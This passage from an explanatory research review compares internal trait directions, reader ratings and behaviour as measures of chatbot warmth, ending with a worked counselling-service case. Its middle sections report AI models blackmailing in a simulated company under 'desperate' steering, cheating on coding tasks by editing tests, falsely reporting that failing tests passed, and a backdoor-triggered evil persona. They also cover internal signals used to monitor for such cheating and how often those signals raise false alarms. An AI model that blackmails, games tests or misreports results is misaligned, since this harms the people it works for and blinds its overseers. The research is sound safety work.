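The levels also depend on how the researchers rescaled the scores. Suppose a participant's instructions have a raw empathy score of 1.2 and the most extreme prompt scored 2.4, so the rescaled score is 0.5. If 5 is the midpoint of the prediction scale, a prediction of 8 becomes 0.6, which is too high. If the most extreme prompt had scored only 1.5, the rescaled score would be 0.8 and the same prediction would be too low. Two empathetic chatbots would rank in the same order either way.

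Prompt length could also explain a mismatch. Karny and colleagues noticed that shorter prompts scored further from zero than longer prompts with the same meaning. Their extreme prompts were one to five sentences long, so the short ones probably set the maximum. A participant who wrote a long paragraph would then get a low score for a strong request, and the prediction would look too optimistic.

A misplaced zero can explain why people *underestimated* seriousness, while length can't. Funny and serious are opposite ends of one scale. If instructions that ask for neither get a score on the serious side, most chatbots will score as more serious and less funny than their designers expected. The results for honest and sycophantic, and for casual and formal, fit the same explanation, so three misplaced zeros could account for six of the eleven differences.

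The researchers' platform saved all the conversations, so independent readers could still rate the replies on the participants' own scales. If the readers' average ratings matched the participants' predictions, the internal scores would need recalibrating. If the ratings were well below the predictions for empathy and honesty, the participants would have been too optimistic. This comparison doesn't use the internal scores, but researchers could also test whether the scores predict readers' ratings better than the participants do.

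A mismatch matters because people may trust a chart that nobody has checked. After the chat, participants who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the others (p = 0.042). This is weak evidence that the chart raised trust, since the change in trust during the session did not differ significantly between the groups. The chart also didn't make people more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour.

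### Generous words and generous decisions

A chatbot can sound warm without doing much for the user, and a projection or a reader's impression of its tone may not reveal this. *Persona Vectors in Games* compares a model's decisions with its internal trait scores and with ratings of its text. Qwen 2.5-7B played economic games, such as one in which it receives 100 dollars and decides how much to give another player. GPT-4.1-mini rated from 0 to 100 how altruistic or forgiving each response was, and extracted the decision, such as a sum of money or a choice to cooperate.

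| Change | Projection | Judge's rating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that encourage altruism | Higher | Higher | More generous |
| Altruism steering, strength 0 to 5, in a game about making amends | Not reported | Tripled | Offer rose by half |
| Forgiveness steering, in a game about trusting a player who kept everything last time | Not reported | Higher | Sent less money |
| Strong steering away from altruism, in two games about dividing money | Not reported | No equally clear rise | Offers rose |

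All three measures moved together when the model was prompted. But prompts that urged selfishness gave ratings and projections much like those with no such prompt. The model may be selfish by default, or the direction may measure altruism but not its opposite, in which case a low altruism score would not mean that a response was selfish. Similarly, a low warmth score could mean that a response lacked friendliness rather than that it was hostile.

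When steered more strongly toward forgiveness, the model talked about "rebuilding confidence" and sent a cautious sum of around 30 dollars. The judge rated this response as highly forgiving, even though the model sent more without steering. The unsteered model also talked more about the other player's difficulties and the possible gain. Whether the steered response is less forgiving depends on whether forgiveness means offering a second chance or taking the risk that a second chance involves.

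*Persona Vectors in Games* reports projections only for the prompted responses, so its results can't show whether the internal score tracks the words or the decisions. Researchers could run the finished steered responses through the unsteered model and check whether the projections track the judge's ratings or the monetary decisions. They should also add human ratings, because GPT-4.1-mini both selected the responses used to build the directions and rated the results, a circularity the paper acknowledges.

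For the counselling service, the equivalent of the money would be practical help from the chatbot, such as offering to fill in a form or finding an earlier appointment. If warmth scores rise with friendly wording while such help becomes rarer, the scores won't reflect a change that clients are likely to care about.

### Signals that the text does not show

Research on cheating suggests that an internal signal can affect a model's behaviour without showing in its text. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along its emotion directions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) recounts that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72%, while steering the other way reduced it to zero. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study for the finding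 that cheating driven by desperation can leave no emotional trace in the text. If so, a reader looking for desperate language would miss those cases. Researchers could measure how often this happens by having readers rate how desperate each transcript sounds, without telling them which ones came from steering.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested a related signal. They had three models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, without using emotional words or saying how the task was going. The difference between the average activations for the two sets of stories gave a direction for "task badness". They then gave the models coding problems with contradictory tests, so a model could pass only by cheating, for example by editing a test.

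In Qwen3.6-27B, the signal rose over the ten turns before the model cheated, from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the typical length of an activation. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The size of the rise distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.77. Steering against the direction reduced cheating on one task from 97% to 39% of runs, which suggests that the signal contributes to cheating. The researchers derived the direction from stories that contained no cheating, so they had not fitted it to the outcome it predicted.

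Such a signal also has limits. In 73% of the runs without cheating, it at some point reached the level at which the model cheated in other runs, so an alarm set at that level would also go off in most runs without cheating. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was about as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs where the model cheated. Steering Qwen towards the state made it write more about frustration and going in circles, so the state was not always hidden. Suppressing the signal completely, at the strongest setting, stopped Qwen from cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed.

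Training can also change what a model expresses. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied Gemma-3-27B, which often responds to repeated rejection with despair. They trained it on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated responses to prefer the calm one in each pair. The share of responses that a language model scored as highly frustrated fell from 35% to 0.3%. They report that internal signs of negative emotion also decreased, which suggests that the training did more than stop the model from writing about distress. But they warn that in more capable models, removing the expression of distress might leave its cause in place.

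A high internal score for an emotion in the user's message is weaker evidence that the model is leaving something unexpressed. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that small Qwen and Llama models tended to give neutral replies to emotional messages unless a line of instruction set a different style, and concludes that representing an emotion differs from having a policy of expressing it. But the emotion was the user's, and a model can represent that a user is furious without any tendency to write a furious reply.

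Some models may contain a direction for a trait without being able to express the trait coherently. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes a direction for harmful behaviour that researchers could detect in a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Steering the base model with this direction mainly made its text incoherent. Adding the direction to a model that could express the behaviour produced it at a rate of 3.55%, compared with 0.90% for a random direction. Researchers who find a trait direction in one version of a chatbot should therefore test it again after further training.

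Similar activations can also produce different text within one model. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) changed the results that a model stores from earlier tokens and reuses. Two of the changes brought the activations about equally close to a target persona, but the texts differed in vocabulary and in how many marks of the persona they contained. The paper limits its claims to its own tests.

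The internal signal and the text can also agree closely. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a model trained to adopt an evil persona when it sees a trigger, larger projections went with stronger expression of the trait, and both stayed near their baseline without the trigger. That training produces a very wide range of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about small differences between ordinary replies. It does show that a gap between signal and text shouldn't be assumed without evidence in each case.

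### Which measure should be the standard?

One position is that readers' ratings are the standard because warmth is a perception. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth by the intent that users infer, so by their definition a signal that no user perceives isn't warmth. Users are also sensitive judges. When Kadambi and colleagues told a chatbot to show medium rather than minimal affective empathy (sharing a person's feelings, as opposed to understanding them), users rated it 0.95 points warmer on a scale of 1 to 7.

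This position requires readers to be right only about how the reply strikes them, not about the model's inner workings. Someone must still decide whose perceptions count, because otherwise a panel's prejudice against a dialect could become part of the standard.

Others give priority to the internal signal, because readers can judge only the text, and developers train models to produce text that people like. A chatbot trained to sound caring will sound caring to readers whether or not it tends to act in the client's interest. If it wrote kindly while pushing clients towards a paid service they didn't need, high warmth ratings would be misleading. Adding more readers wouldn't help, because they would all see the same convincing text. Only a measure that doesn't depend on the impression the text makes could detect that the chatbot wasn't acting in the client's interest.

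Measuring an internal signal doesn't establish what it represents. Goldenberg and Gross argue that the emotion directions in Claude may represent the concepts of emotions rather than emotional states. They write that in people, an emotion reorganises attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, and that brain patterns for the same emotion vary between people and occasions. To them, a consistent fear vector therefore looks more like a learned representation of meaning. Similarly, a warmth direction could be active because the model is processing the idea of kindness, for example while summarising an article about nurses. The emotion directions' effects on blackmail show that they influence behaviour, but representations of concepts can do that too.

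A third position is that the score and the ratings are both fallible measures of a trait that neither defines. We already judge warmth in people this way. We can mistake a shy person for a cold one, and what people say about their own motives can be wrong, so we look at what they do over time. On this view, a mismatch is a reason to look for another measure, such as how often the chatbot offers help that the client did not request.

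Three measures make it possible to estimate how closely each follows what they share. Suppose each one reflects a common trait plus its own error, and the errors are unrelated. The correlation between any two measures is then the product of their correlations with the trait, so for the ratings

correlation with trait = √(r_score,ratings × r_ratings,behaviour/r_score,behaviour)

Suppose the score correlates with the ratings at 0.54 and with behaviour at 0.30, and the ratings correlate with behaviour at 0.45. If the errors in the three measures are unrelated, the ratings correlate with the trait at √(0.54 × 0.45/0.30) = 0.90. The same method gives 0.60 for the score and 0.50 for behaviour. That would justify giving the ratings more weight than the score when the two disagree. However, readers probably rate replies that offer help as warmer, in which case the errors in the ratings and behaviour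 are related and 0.90 is too high. The method also assumes that all three measures reflect a single trait, but friendliness and good intentions may be separate traits.

A service that monitors user experience needs to know which replies clients will find cold, so a score that disagrees with representative readers is wrong for that purpose. The service can fit the score to ratings, check it on new replies and recalibrate it when its clients change.

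To detect a concealed disposition, a developer should derive the direction from situations that involve the disposition, as was done for the task-badness direction, and test it against behaviour that the text did not reveal. Ridge regression on readers' ratings is unsuitable because it gives little weight to anything that doesn't affect those ratings, and so loses most of the information needed to find concealment. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues could check their signal because editing a test leaves a record. Checking a claim that a chatbot is secretly cold requires a similar record, such as advice that costs clients money or fewer offers of help when nobody is likely to check. Without one, the service cannot tell a concealed disposition from a badly built direction.

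The third position suits researchers who want to claim that a model *is* warm in some sense beyond its effect on readers. They need to use several measures with different weaknesses and state what evidence would count against the claim.

### A warm reply with a low score

In this invented case, a client writes to the counselling service: "Just home from a twelve-hour shift. First chemo session is Thursday. What do I need to bring?" The chatbot replies: "You've had a long day, so here's the short version. Bring a jumper, a phone charger and something to read. One visitor can stay with you throughout. I've put the car park first on your list, so you won't have to search for it on Thursday."

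Ten readers give the reply an average warmth rating of 6.3 out of 7. Its internal score is 1.4 standard deviations below the average for ordinary replies. Ratings average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation with the internal score is 0.55, so the predicted rating is 5 − 0.55 × 1.4 = 4.2. The readers' average is 2.1 points higher.

1. **Collect new ratings.** If the gap shrank by the expected amount, ten new readers would give about 5.7. They give 6.1, so noise in the first panel's ratings explains little of the mismatch.

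2. **Check the score.** The service confirms that it averaged over the reply's tokens and left out the client's message. It then scores the reply with directions built from two separate halves of the contrast prompts, and gets −1.5 and −1.2. The low score doesn't depend on a few odd prompts.

3. **Score each sentence.** The four sentences score between −2.0 and −0.9. There is no high-scoring passage for the average to hide.

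4. **Change the client's message.** The service puts the same reply after "What should I bring to chemotherapy?" and the score is −1.3. Other replies about health worries average −0.2. Neither the client's wording nor the topic explains much.

5. **Find the readers' cues.** New readers mark the words that made the reply seem warm. Most choose "You've had a long day" and "so you won't have to search for it on Thursday". The service writes two more versions and has separate readers rate each one.

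| Version | Warmth rating | Internal score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 | −1.4 |
| Without the two marked phrases | 4.7 | −1.3 |
| Original with "I'm so sorry you're going through this" added | 6.2 | 0.2 |

Removing the marked phrases lowers the human rating by 1.4 points but barely affects the score. Adding a conventional expression of sympathy raises the score by 1.6 standard deviations but barely affects the rating. The direction appears to respond to stated sympathy but not to practical consideration.

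6. **Compare meanings.** One panel rates how friendly the original reply seems and another rates how sincerely it wishes the client well. The averages are 5.0 and 6.5. The readers' warmth rating is closer to sincerity, which fits the definition of warmth as good intentions.

7. **Test for concealed coldness.** A second model also gives the reply a low warmth score (−1.2), which suggests that the low score comes from the wording. The service then has the client write "I'm scared", and generates 20 continuations of this conversation and 20 of one in which the chatbot's first reply had a high score. Readers give them average warmth ratings of 5.8 and 5.7, and the chatbot offers practical help equally often in both. Nothing here suggests that the chatbot was less well disposed towards the client than its reply implied.

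8. **Test the explanation on other replies.** One reply can't justify rebuilding the score. The service writes 30 pairs of replies to new messages, the same except that one of each pair contains a considerate detail. If readers prefer those replies and the score misses the difference, the service adds contrast prompts such as "Show care through what you do for the person, without describing your feelings". It rebuilds the direction and tests it on messages that played no part in the diagnosis. Until then, a person should read any short, practical reply that the score flags as cold.
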